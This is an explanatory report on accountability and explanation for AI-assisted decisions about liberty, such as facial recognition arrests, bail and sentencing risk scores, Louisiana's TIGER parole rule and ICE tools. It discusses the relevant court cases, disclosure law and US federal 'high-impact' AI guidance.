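# Accountability and explanation for AI-assisted decisions about liberty

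## What is an AI-assisted decision about liberty, and who is owed an account of it?

A decision about liberty is AI-assisted when an official or public body formally makes the decision to arrest, detain, release or supervise someone and relies on an AI system's output to do so. Police officers, judges, prison managers, parole boards and immigration caseworkers all make such decisions. The output may be a score, a match between two photographs, a summary of a file or a proposed course of action. Any of these counts as a recommendation, because it is meant to inform what the official does next.

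The systems vary in complexity. One bail score that four US states have adopted statewide is a sum that a clerk could do on paper. Other scores come from models trained on tens of thousands of past cases, and some newer tools are language models, which read and write ordinary text. When someone who has lost their liberty asks how it happened, a lawyer can check line by line how some systems produced their results, but other systems leave very little to check.

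### Where the decisions arise

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a face-matching app called Mobile Fortify when they stop people. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Tech Policy Press) describes an immigration raid in which the app misidentified the same woman twice.

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the accused goes home to await trial, and on what terms. Many US courts give the judge a score from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which estimates the likelihood of a missed court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from the organisation that supports the tool, lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users. The score's role varies by place. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in four Utah counties, where judges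 made the first bail decision from papers alone, with nobody speaking for the defendant. They had the charges, a sworn paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal record they chose to look up and, for some defendants, the PSA printout. At the same sitting, the judge ruled on probable cause, the factual basis that the US Constitution requires for an arrest. The score has a narrower role in Multnomah County, Oregon. According to *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), judges there use it only to set how closely the county monitors the people they release, not to choose between detention and release.

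Imai and colleagues describe risk scores as a routine input to sentencing too, though their sources for this claim are from 2018 and 2019.

In England and Wales, the prison service gives each prisoner a security category, which determines the kind of prison they live in. Staff used a Categorisation tool for around 50,000 first decisions and 83,000 later ones in the year to November 2024. The tool's inputs include a model's prediction of how many violent incidents will involve the prisoner over the next year. The service's public record of that model, HMPPS's *Violence in Prisons Estimator*, emphasises support for prisoners at risk of violence and human review of every category. The Ministry of Justice, by contrast, said in a press release that AI predictions inform decisions to place dangerous prisoners under tighter supervision.

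Louisiana goes furthest, using a computerised risk score called TIGER to determine who may apply for parole. Prisoners already incarcerated when the law changed in 2024 may apply only if they are rated low risk. ProPublica, working with Verite News, reported in April 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although some were ineligible for other reasons. A later ProPublica analysis found the rule still in place.

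UK immigration caseworkers use a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), and its role in detention is disputed. The campaign group Privacy International says in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025) that IPIC's recommendations inform decisions on detention and removal. The Home Office, the ministry responsible, says that IPIC only picks out which case a caseworker should take up next and never recommends granting or refusing bail. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, accepted the ministry's account in a freedom of information case, ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). Both descriptions could be accurate, because a tool that moves a case ahead of others affects who faces detention even if it never recommends detaining anyone.

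Compulsory psychiatric detention is also a decision about liberty. Clinicians and tribunals confine people based on a judgement about risk, so a score or a summary could influence that judgement much as it influences bail decisions.

### Five kinds of system

What an outsider can learn about a recommendation depends first on how the system produces it. With a points formula, the answer can be everything. These are the points that Lovins and Magnuson give for the part of the PSA that concerns new arrests:

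| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed pretrial court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 |

The total, from 0 to 13, places the person in one of six groups. A 21-year-old with a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one recent missed court date scores 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7, which means Group 5. If the defence lawyer can show that prosecutors had dropped the pending charge before the new offence, the total falls to 4 and the client moves to Group 3. The lawyer can check for such errors on the Utah printout, which lists the inputs and the criminal-history events behind them. But the arithmetic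 doesn't explain why a pending charge adds three points and a felony conviction adds one. Lovins and Magnuson also point out that the tool describes how groups of similar people behaved and doesn't give an actual probability for a single person.

In a trained classifier, software works out the weights from past cases. (Strictly, a classifier sorts cases into classes, but people use the word loosely for models that output a number.) How much anyone can see afterwards depends on the design. The prison service built its violence estimator as an Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. Roughly,

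prediction = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(days since last assault) + f₃(number of assaults) + …

with the shape of each curve learned from about 45,000 prisoner records. Because the parts add up, staff can see how much of an estimate comes from age and how much from past violence. HMPPS records that the developers put interpretability and fairness ahead of the best possible predictive performance. ICE's Hurricane Score was a barer affair. DHS's *Hurricane Score* (2025), an entry in the US Department of Homeland Security's inventory of AI uses, describes a model that rated from 1 to 5 the risk that a migrant under supervision would abscond, with no route for the individual to appeal. ICE has since retired it, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

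One risk score can also be an input to another. The campaign group Statewatch describes reoffending predictors in England and Wales that use an earlier risk score along with a prison officer's marks for things like "attitudes" and "temper control". Anyone who wants to trace the final score has to examine both the earlier score and the officer's opinion.

A face matcher turns each image into a long list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. An expert can recover the two pictures, the similarity score, the cut-off for a match and the runners-up. What the expert cannot usually recover is a feature that a witness could point to, such as a scar or the line of a jaw. Software for mixed DNA samples reports a likelihood ratio:

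LR = P(DNA result if the suspect contributed) ÷ P(DNA result if an unknown person contributed)

A ratio of 1,000 means the result is a thousand times more probable if the first assumption is true than if the second is. It is not the probability that the suspect contributed, which also depends on the other evidence in the case.

Language models are mostly used earlier in the process, when someone has to read or write up a file. Tech Policy Press reports that ICE uses commercial models to review, sort and translate tips. *'AI for all'*, in Civil Service World, describes a tool for probation officers in England and Wales that halved note-taking time in pilots. If the authority keeps the source document, the instruction, the summary and the model version, a lawyer can compare the summary with the source to check for anything the model left out or made up. The model will also give reasons on request,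 but they may not describe how it arrived at the summary.

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as search, databases or other models. In a chain of agents, one might fetch a prisoner's disciplinary record, another condense it and a third propose a security category. A trace is the stored record of these steps, and can show which documents each agent opened and what it passed on. Without a trace, the official sees only the final proposal and may be unable to tell that an agent misread something in the first step.

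Authorities may disclose much less about a system than people could in principle find out. The Home Office describes IPIC as a set of rules that include or exclude cases on fixed conditions, with no training on data, so a caseworker could in theory read out the rule that selected a given file. But the ICO allowed the Home Office to withhold the criteria, on the ground that people could use them to evade immigration control. If a simple rule is kept secret, the migrant concerned can't challenge it any more easily than a complicated model.

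Regulators look more at what officials use a system for than at how it works. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* describes how the EU's AI Act does this for policing. The Act bans tools that predict offending solely from profiling or personality traits. It classifies tools that assess the reliability of evidence as high-risk, which brings duties on record keeping and human oversight. Software that helps investigators sort large bodies of data falls outside both groups and is subject mainly to voluntary standards. US federal guidance treats a use of AI as "high-impact" when the output serves as a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. The Department of Homeland Security has more than 50 such uses, according to FedScoop. Either test could miss a summary that officially counts as preparation, even if it is the only version of the file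 that the official reads.

### Four things people call an explanation

A prisoner or judge who asks for an explanation may want any of four things. The first is how the system works in general, including its inputs, its weights and the data used to build it. The second is what caused this particular output. An explanation of the cause is faithful if it states the cause correctly, and post-hoc if a separate method produces it afterwards. A post-hoc explanation may or may not be faithful. The third is what justifies the decision, which depends on law and evidence as much as on software. The fourth is who is accountable for the decision.

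Calvin Alexander's case shows that a person can be given the legal justification for a decision without learning how the score behind it was calculated. Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence in Louisiana and had a parole hearing coming up. Two months before the hearing, ProPublica reports, prison officials wrote to tell him that he was no longer eligible. TIGER had rated him a moderate risk, and the new law excluded anyone rated above low. "We have no idea of how they come up with these scores," he told the reporters in a dictated letter. The corrections department did not answer the reporters' questions about the tool either.

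If the department had instead published every factor and weight, Alexander would have known how TIGER works but not which entries in his own record had raised his rating above low. If it had told him that an old parole violation made the difference, he would have known the cause of his rating, but not how the tool rates other people or why a violation from decades ago should keep him from getting a hearing now. If it had sent him only the name of the official responsible for the score, he would have known whom to contact but would have had no grounds for challenging it.

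### Who asks, and what the law gives them

The defence lawyer wants to contest one client's case, so cares most about what caused the output in that case and whether the inputs were right. The main way to find out is disclosure (called discovery in the United States), in which one side hands over material to the other before or during a case. Buckland (2025), in *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System*, writes that in England and Wales the defence needs to see all relevant material to ensure that the prosecution is proceeding fairly. Disclosure should be easy for the PSA, and APPR tells courts to give the scores to the accused and to defence counsel. But a lawyer can't ask about a tool without knowing that it played a part. US asylum officials use software that flags applications for extra scrutiny, and according to Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as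 a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, they do not tell applicants when it has flagged them.

A court has to decide the case lawfully. At a trial, it may have to rule on whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the judge or jury may consider it at all. How much weight the evidence deserves is a separate question. In US federal courts, for example, a judge must find expert evidence reliable enough before a jury hears it.

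Courts also consider these systems in judicial review, where they examine whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was right. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England and Wales found South Wales Police's use of facial recognition unlawful, partly because the force had not properly assessed how it might affect minority communities. The court did not rule out police use of the technology, and Buckland recounts that the force resumed using it after doing the assessments.

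A public body may also have a duty to give reasons, meaning a legal obligation to explain its decision. In England and Wales, statutes and judge-made law impose this duty for many decisions, but not all. Keeping a record of reasons is related but different. The Home Office's *Detention and Case Progression Review* (2026) has staff fill in a form explaining the reasons for each decision to detain. How much the form discloses about a tool depends on what the caseworker chooses to write.

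Someone harmed by a bad decision may want compensation. The claim will often depend on a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone. In England and Wales, the claimant has to show that the public body owed them this duty, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. The hardest part is often showing that the duty existed.

A public inquiry is an official investigation, often with power to compel documents and witnesses, into what went wrong across many cases. It needs information that a single case file rarely contains, such as old versions of the software, error reports, warnings from staff and the names of the people who approved the system. It may first have to find out which systems existed. Mackler reports that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, according to records that advocacy groups obtained through litigation, while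 the department's public inventory listed 23.

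## Can a machine's output alone justify arrest, detention or a longer sentence?

In early November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a wrongful-arrest lawsuit against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the Florence Police Department, to proceed. Kilmer allegedly relied on facial recognition alone to identify a person who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank. The software matched the suspect to Alain Vizcay Osorio, and police arrested and jailed him in 2024, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had been somewhere else when the suspect tried to cash the cheque. Osorio then sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

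Kilmer asked the court to dismiss the case, and Judge S. Chad Meredith refused. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. There was a warrant, but Meredith saw "good reason" to think no court would have issued it if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

On a motion to dismiss, a US court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. So Meredith has not found that Kilmer relied on the match alone. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and can still contest the facts. The ruling comes from one trial judge, and other courts are free to disagree.

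Kilmer had also claimed qualified immunity, a US doctrine that protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a constitutional right that was clearly established at the time. The doctrine can be a serious obstacle when a technology is new, because the first people it harms may find no earlier case close enough to their own. Kilmer argued that Osorio had not shown a breach of clearly established law. Meredith held that the doctrine did not shield the detective at this stage, which suggests that a plaintiff doesn't need an earlier ruling specifically about face matching.

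The complaint points out that Florence's own policy treats a match as an investigative lead, not as proof of identity. A template policy for Kentucky police from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) also specifies that facial recognition does not by itself establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. Breaking a department's rules doesn't automatically violate the US Constitution, but those rules make it harder for a detective to argue that nobody could have known a match wasn't enough for an arrest. The EU's AI Act makes a similar limit law for systems that search recorded footage. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the system's output.

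### How much a match proves

Suppose police search a database of 10 million faces with software that wrongly matches one pair of different people in every 100,000 comparisons. That sounds very accurate. But the software makes 10 million comparisons, so the expected number of wrong candidates is

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

If the culprit is in the database and the software finds them, there are about 101 candidates and one of them is right. Before anyone looks at other evidence, the chance that a given candidate is the culprit is about 1%. The error rate per comparison is the same for a smaller database, but the result is very different:

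| Faces searched | Expected wrong candidates | Rough chance that a given candidate is the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 million | 10 | 9% |
| 10 million | 100 | 1% |

These figures hold only if the culprit is in the database. If the chance of that is only 50%, the last figure falls to about 0.5%. If the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is innocent, however high the scores.

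The calculation understates the software's accuracy a little, because the system ranks the hundred candidates and investigators don't pick from them at random. With a sharp, front-facing photograph, the right person will often come first. But someone comes first even when the culprit isn't in the database, and that person is the closest lookalike among 10 million people. Error rates measured on good photographs are also a poor guide to how the software will perform on a blurred one.

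The score attached to a face recognition match measures similarity rather than the probability of guilt. In a Florida case, the software reported 93% for a man named Robert Dillon. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* describes this as a similarity score from FACES, a system run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office. To convert it into a probability of guilt, one would need to know how many faces the system searched, how often innocent people score 93% on an image of that quality, and how likely the culprit was to be in the database.

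Probable cause is a fairly low standard. The US Supreme Court requires a "fair probability", which is less than the proof needed to convict, and has declined to express this as a percentage. A match from searching a sharp photograph against a small group of plausible suspects might come close to meeting it, but being one of a hundred candidates returned by a search would not, on any ordinary reading.

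### What counts as corroboration

If a match needs supporting evidence, the next question is what kind. Few police officers will admit to relying on a match alone, and most of these cases include at least one other piece of evidence.

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, ran a facial recognition search using a photograph of a screen. They came to suspect Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, at the other end of the state, over an incident at a McDonald's. According to *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026), a statement from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Dillon, the arrest warrant rested on the match and a photo line-up. The ACLU counts this among 15 known wrongful arrests involving false facial recognition matches.

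The ACLU (2024) argued in a brief in an earlier case that a line-up is suggestive when the suspect comes solely from a face search. The software has picked out someone who resembles the culprit, and the police then ask the witness which person resembles the culprit. If the software is wrong, the witness is likely to make the same mistake for the same reason. The line-up is therefore not independent evidence, even though a human witness makes the choice.

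The likelihood ratio, which DNA software also reports, can put rough numbers on this. Suppose a suspect starts with one chance in 101 of being guilty, or odds of 1 to 100, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 80% of the time. In an ordinary six-person line-up, witnesses might pick an innocent suspect one time in six, so a positive choice multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.8 ÷ 0.167, or about 4.8. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses would pick half the time, the choice multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and the probability of guilt rises from about 1% to 1.6%. If police instead find that the suspect's phone was near the scene, which would be true of the culprit and of one innocent person in a thousand, the odds become 10 to 1, or about 91%. These inputs are invented, but they show why evidence about where a person was helps much more than a second opinion about their face.

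It can also clear them. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in Dillon's case lists facts that the officer allegedly knew and left out of the warrant application:

- The image used for the search was of low quality.
- A licence-plate database indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county on the days around the incident.
- The suspect was supposedly a "regular" at the restaurant, which makes little sense for someone living in Fort Myers.
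- Dillon had firmly denied involvement, and his distinctive physical features differed from the suspect's.

Dillon's lawyers contend in the complaint that no reasonable magistrate who had read all of this would have found probable cause. Dillon sued the Jacksonville Beach police and two sheriff's offices in June 2026 and has since amended the complaint. These are allegations, and the defendants will have their own account of what the officer knew.

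Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee, makes a similar allegation after a much longer detention. A face search had led police to suspect her of stealing from banks in North Dakota, and she was in jail for almost six months, although she says she had never been to that state. *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match* (Agraz, 2026) reports that she filed a $10 million federal lawsuit against the city of Fargo and detective Lucas Heck on 15 September 2026. She alleges that investigators pursued her despite evidence that she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. The case was still pending in November.

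Lipps has some support from *Kuehl v. Burtis* (1999), in which the federal appeals court that covers North Dakota held that an officer considering an arrest may not disregard evidence that clearly points to innocence. But US police who have probable cause generally don't have to keep investigating in case they are wrong. Much may therefore depend on whether the Fargo detective already had the evidence about Tennessee or could easily have found it.

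Porcha Woodruff's suit in Detroit shows that these plaintiffs may not win. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her in February 2023 for a carjacking, partly because of a face match, and she spent 10 hours in jail. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that the federal judge, Judith Levy, called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the claim against the officer. Osorio alleges that the detective had only a match, whereas the victim in Woodruff's case had also picked her from a photo line-up. If courts accept a line-up of the software's own candidates as corroboration, police may find the Kentucky rule easy to satisfy.

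### When the judge doesn't know about the software

A judge cannot discount a facial recognition match without knowing about it. In *State v. Tolbert*, an Ohio murder case, the search warrant application did not mention facial recognition.

In February 2024 a man followed another along a Cleveland street, shot him twice and ran off. Cameras recorded the shooting but did not capture a usable image of the gunman's face. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with the same build, hairstyle, clothing and walk as the gunman leave the area of 403 East 152nd Street and go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, an intelligence office that serves several police agencies. The office searched for the face with Clearview AI, a commercial facial recognition service. According to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025),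 the search produced eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert.

According to *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025), an opinion for Ohio's Eighth District Court of Appeals, the detective then swore that police, "utilizing the Fusion center", had "received an identification" of the man and learned that he was on parole at Apartment 1 of the same address. The detective's statement omitted the photographs of other people and a disclaimer on the search report. The disclaimer described the results as investigative leads, required officers to verify them independently and ruled out their use in "any court filing". A warrant application is a court filing, so if the detective had followed the disclaimer strictly, the application could not have included the match, however it was described.

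In the US, a defendant can challenge a misleading warrant application under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). To get a hearing, the defendant must make a substantial showing that the officer included a false statement, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the finding of probable cause depended on it. At the hearing, the defendant must prove this on the balance of probabilities. The court then disregards the false material, and if the rest of the application doesn't establish probable cause, the warrant is void and the prosecution can't use the evidence found with it. Courts treat an omission as a false statement if the officer meant to mislead the judge or was reckless about doing so.

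In January 2025, the trial judge excluded the evidence, comparing the Fusion Center to an anonymous informant. The evidence included a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit, and the gunman had worn dark Adidas clothing. The appeals court reversed the order in September 2025 without endorsing the warrant. Calabrese explained that the trial judge had never decided whether the application contained false or misleading statements, so the case had to go back for the judge to decide that.

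On 6 January 2026 the trial court found that the application contained statements that were deliberately false or showed reckless disregard for the truth, that the rest of the application did not establish probable cause, and that the evidence was inadmissible. The state appealed three days later. This second appeal was still in progress in late April, according to *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a summary of a brief from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL).

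The dispute is over whether the rest of the application justified the warrant without the "identification". The prosecution can cite the resemblance and a sentence in the application about the same man going in and out of the front entrance of number 403. According to a later police report, this entrance opens directly into Apartment 1, but the judge who signed the warrant didn't have that report. The defence says that footage from the night of the shooting shows the suspect entering and leaving a different building, number 363. The question is closer than in Osorio's case because the detectives here had done a good deal of work before they ran the search.

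This holds even if the match was correct. Courts assess probable cause on what the judge knew when signing the warrant, so later finding a gun in the flat cannot make a bad application valid. The prosecution said it would not use the match at trial, so the court held no hearing on whether the software was reliable. A face search can therefore lead police to a suspect and help them get a warrant without anyone testing it in court.

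By leaving out the software, the detective got a warrant that survived for almost a year. Disclosing the use of software can instead lead to a suspect's release. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) describes an Arizona judge who released a man suspected of drink-driving after learning that the arresting officer had used an AI tool to write the arrest report. The judge found no probable cause. The software had helped to put the officer's observations into words but hadn't identified anyone. Still, a judge deciding probable cause often has only the officer's written account, and if a language model supplied some of the wording, it is hard to know which details the officer actually saw.

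### Detention before any finding of guilt

Detention after arrest usually requires a decision about the individual, which limits how far an authority can let software decide. ICE has used a risk assessment program to recommend whether to detain or release people while their immigration cases continue. In 2017 the agency changed the program so that it could no longer recommend release. According to figures in a later lawsuit, the New York office then went from releasing about 47% of people rated low risk to releasing about 3%.

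In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a federal judge in New York concluded that the office probably had a policy of refusing release to almost everyone, and that this policy probably breached both immigration law and the Constitution. The judge ordered the office to resume deciding each case individually. The ruling was preliminary, and the agency's policy was as much at fault as its program. But an agency that removes a possible answer from its software decides part of each case before meeting the person.

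### Sentencing and the *Loomis* compromise

A judge has more discretion when sentencing than when signing a warrant, because the defendant has been convicted and US judges may consider many kinds of information about a person's past and prospects. This discretion allowed risk scores to be used in sentencing. The leading decision on their use is *State v. Loomis*, from the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016.

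Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated Loomis high on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores among the reasons for refusing probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by supervision.

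Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his constitutional right to due process for three reasons. First, the company that owned COMPAS kept the tool's weights secret, so nobody could check whether the score was accurate. Second, the tool described groups, while a defendant is entitled to an individual sentence. Third, it took sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the accuracy of the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers, even if the formula stayed secret. It agreed that relying mainly on group data would be a problem for individual sentencing, but found that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It saw the use of sex as a way to make the predictions more accurate, because men and women reoffend at different rates.

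The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether they can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give reasons for the sentence other than the score. Every sentencing report that includes COMPAS must carry written warnings stating, among other things, that the weights are secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.

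So in Wisconsin a score alone cannot justify a longer sentence. This rule is weak because it depends on whether the score was "determinative", meaning that the sentence would have been different without it, and a written judgment rarely shows that. Almost every criminal case offers other reasons for a severe sentence, and a judge can list them however much the score contributed. In Loomis's case the trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the state Supreme Court accepted this. The judge may have been right, but people are bad at identifying what influenced them, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, can affect them without their noticing.

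A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* objected that these warnings alert judges to criticisms of the tool without conveying how strong those criticisms are. A judge who reads that a score may overstate the risk for some groups can't tell from the warning whether to treat an 8 out of 10 as a 7, treat it as a 4, or ignore it. They will probably note the warning and use the score as they would have without it.

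Most people don't go on to commit violent crimes, so even a useful predictor of violence will flag many people who never commit one. In 2016, ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that only 20% of the people the tool had marked as likely to commit a violent crime did so over the next two years. A judge who hears "high risk of violence" may assume the chance is well above one in five.

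There is still a reasonable case for the Wisconsin court's approach. Judges predicted reoffending long before they had software, mostly from experience and impressions that no defendant could inspect. A score can be compared with what happened later, across thousands of cases. A low score may also lead a judge to keep a low-risk offender out of prison. But this argument only supports scores that outsiders can test, and the score in *Loomis* used a secret formula that had not been validated locally.

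### Louisiana's parole rule

Louisiana's parole law makes the score decisive, which the Wisconsin court said a score could not be. A prisoner with a moderate or high TIGER rating doesn't get a hearing at which the parole board could give the rating less weight. Calvin Alexander lost his hearing because his rating was moderate, so the board never weighed the rating against his age and health.

The corrections department had adopted TIGER to match prisoners with rehabilitation programmes. According to ProPublica, the score is based on a prisoner's past, including work history, criminal record and age at first arrest, and gives no credit for what the prisoner has done since. That may be tolerable when allocating courses, where a mistake puts someone in the wrong class, but it is much harder to defend in a test for parole, which is largely meant to determine whether someone has changed.

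A defender of Louisiana's rule could argue that a legislature free to refuse parole to everyone can also limit it to prisoners with a low score. The US Supreme Court held in *Greenholtz* (1979) that the Constitution gives convicted prisoners no general right to parole, and Louisiana has abolished it for most crimes committed since August 2024. A fixed rule is also predictable and doesn't vary with the mood of a parole board.

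This works better for future offenders than for people already serving their sentences. The Constitution prohibits laws that increase the punishment for a crime after it was committed. Under *Garner v. Jones* (2000), a change to parole rules violates that prohibition if it creates a significant risk of longer imprisonment. A prisoner who could have had a hearing under the old law and now cannot seems to have a serious argument. The state could reply that people rated moderate or high would rarely have won parole anyway, and the prisoner would then need evidence of how often such people used to win it.

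*Loomis* would do little to help that prisoner. It binds only Wisconsin's courts and concerns how a sentencing judge may use a score, whereas Louisiana's legislature has made the score itself determine whether a prisoner can get a parole hearing. This hard cut-off makes an error in any input more serious. If an outdated conviction moves a bail score up one group, the judge can still release the accused. The same error in a TIGER score can move a prisoner from low to moderate risk, and no parole board will then hear the case unless someone finds the mistake and gets the department to correct it.

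## Does a human decision-maker supply the missing judgement?

Louisiana's parole rule is unusual because nobody can overrule the score. Elsewhere an official usually makes the final decision. When asked how well they have checked a tool, public bodies often point to this and argue that a person who knows the case will notice when the tool is wrong. European law also puts special limits on decisions that are solely automated. In the US federal government, an official's role can determine whether a tool needs extra safeguards.

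### The "principal basis" test

An April 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a significant decision. A federal agency that uses AI this way must test the tool before deploying it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, offer those affected a human review and an appeal. The agency must stop using a tool that doesn't comply, although its chief AI officer can waive requirements and small pilots are exempt.

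OMB presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact when their output is a principal basis for what an agency does. In law enforcement, these include identifying suspects, matching faces, tracking people's location and assessing risk for bail, sentencing or parole. An agency can rebut the presumption by documenting why a particular use doesn't meet the definition.

The wording is "a principal basis", not "the principal basis". Just Security, a US law and policy site, interpreted the same phrase in the previous administration's policy to cover any important factor in a decision, even if it wasn't the main one. OMB also says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. On the face of it, then, an agency can't avoid the duties just by having an official approve the decision.

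The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, often comes close to assuming that a human decision-maker supplies the missing judgement. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the department's January inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not". For most of those 46, the department's reason was that the tool only supports a decision.

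Another federal agency has since explained when that reason would hold. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memo from the director of the government's personnel office, calls the inquiry "functional, not formal". The AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official reads the underlying documents, evaluates them and reaches an independent conclusion. If officials in practice ratify the output without examining the record, it is a principal basis, whatever the formal procedure. A written rationale that merely repeats the AI's rationale also fails the test.

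Kupor's guidance covers only hiring, and OMB's memo prevails if the two conflict. But the guidance interprets the same phrase that DHS relies on, and it would be odd if a rejected job applicant were entitled to a more thorough review than someone facing arrest.

### ELITE and the Oregon arrests

ICE has used a Palantir product called ELITE since June 2025. DHS says in its inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, that language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants. The department presumed that this use was high-impact, then decided otherwise on the grounds that the outputs are only "normalized address data" and that officers review and validate them before deciding what to do.

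ICE's internal material describes a more ambitious tool, with functions and a data source that the inventory entry doesn't mention. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reports that the tool fills a map with potential deportation targets, brings up a dossier on each person and gives a confidence score for their current address. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services.

The two accounts could both be true, because the language model may only extract addresses while ordinary software draws the map. In that case DHS has classified one component, but officers use the whole product. A misread address can still put the wrong home on the map.

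Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that an officer, testifying under oath in the Oregon lawsuit *M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley*, compared ELITE to Google Maps. The app mapped people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean anyone who had ever had contact with the immigration authorities, including people who had since become US citizens. The court also heard that ELITE's leads were generally "not accurate".

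On 30 October 2025, ICE agents went to an apartment complex in Woodburn after receiving "intelligence" from their Portland office. They picked number plates at random for a colleague to run through a database. When a man got into a white van, they concluded that its registered owner was on a target list, and they followed the van without confirming who was driving. The episode shows how little checking there could be between a lead and a stop, but it isn't clear that ELITE produced the original intelligence, so the episode doesn't prove that its map caused the arrests that followed.

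The lead plaintiff, one of the people arrested, is the woman whom Mobile Fortify misidentified twice. The officer who photographed her testified that he "wasn't sure if it was her or not". She had entered the country on a valid visa, but her arrest record listed the entry as unlawful, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Agents Bare Surveillance Tech Use in Deportation Frenzy*. ICE took her to a detention centre in Washington state and released her the next day.

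US immigration law requires an officer to exercise judgement before making an arrest like this without a warrant. The officer must have reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before anyone can obtain a warrant. In February 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found that ICE probably had a practice in Oregon of making these arrests without assessing escape risk. He ordered officers to assess that risk individually before each arrest and to document the circumstances. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* records that the government appealed in April. Its lawyers had argued that new instructions from ICE's acting director had already solved the problem.

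People were involved at every stage in Woodburn, but on the judge's preliminary findings they didn't make the judgement the law required. Neither app could have supplied it, because a face match or an address is little evidence of whether someone is about to flee.

### What the inventory leaves out

DHS's January inventory lists Mobile Fortify as high-impact, although critics sometimes describe it as another tool the department has exempted. ICE began using the app in May 2025, before its safeguards were ready. DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, the January inventory entry, still listed testing, the impact assessment, monitoring, the fail-safe and the appeal process as "in progress". Officers who follow ICE's advice about the app aren't reviewing its matches. According to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, ICE told members of Congress that the app gives a "definitive"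 determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate.

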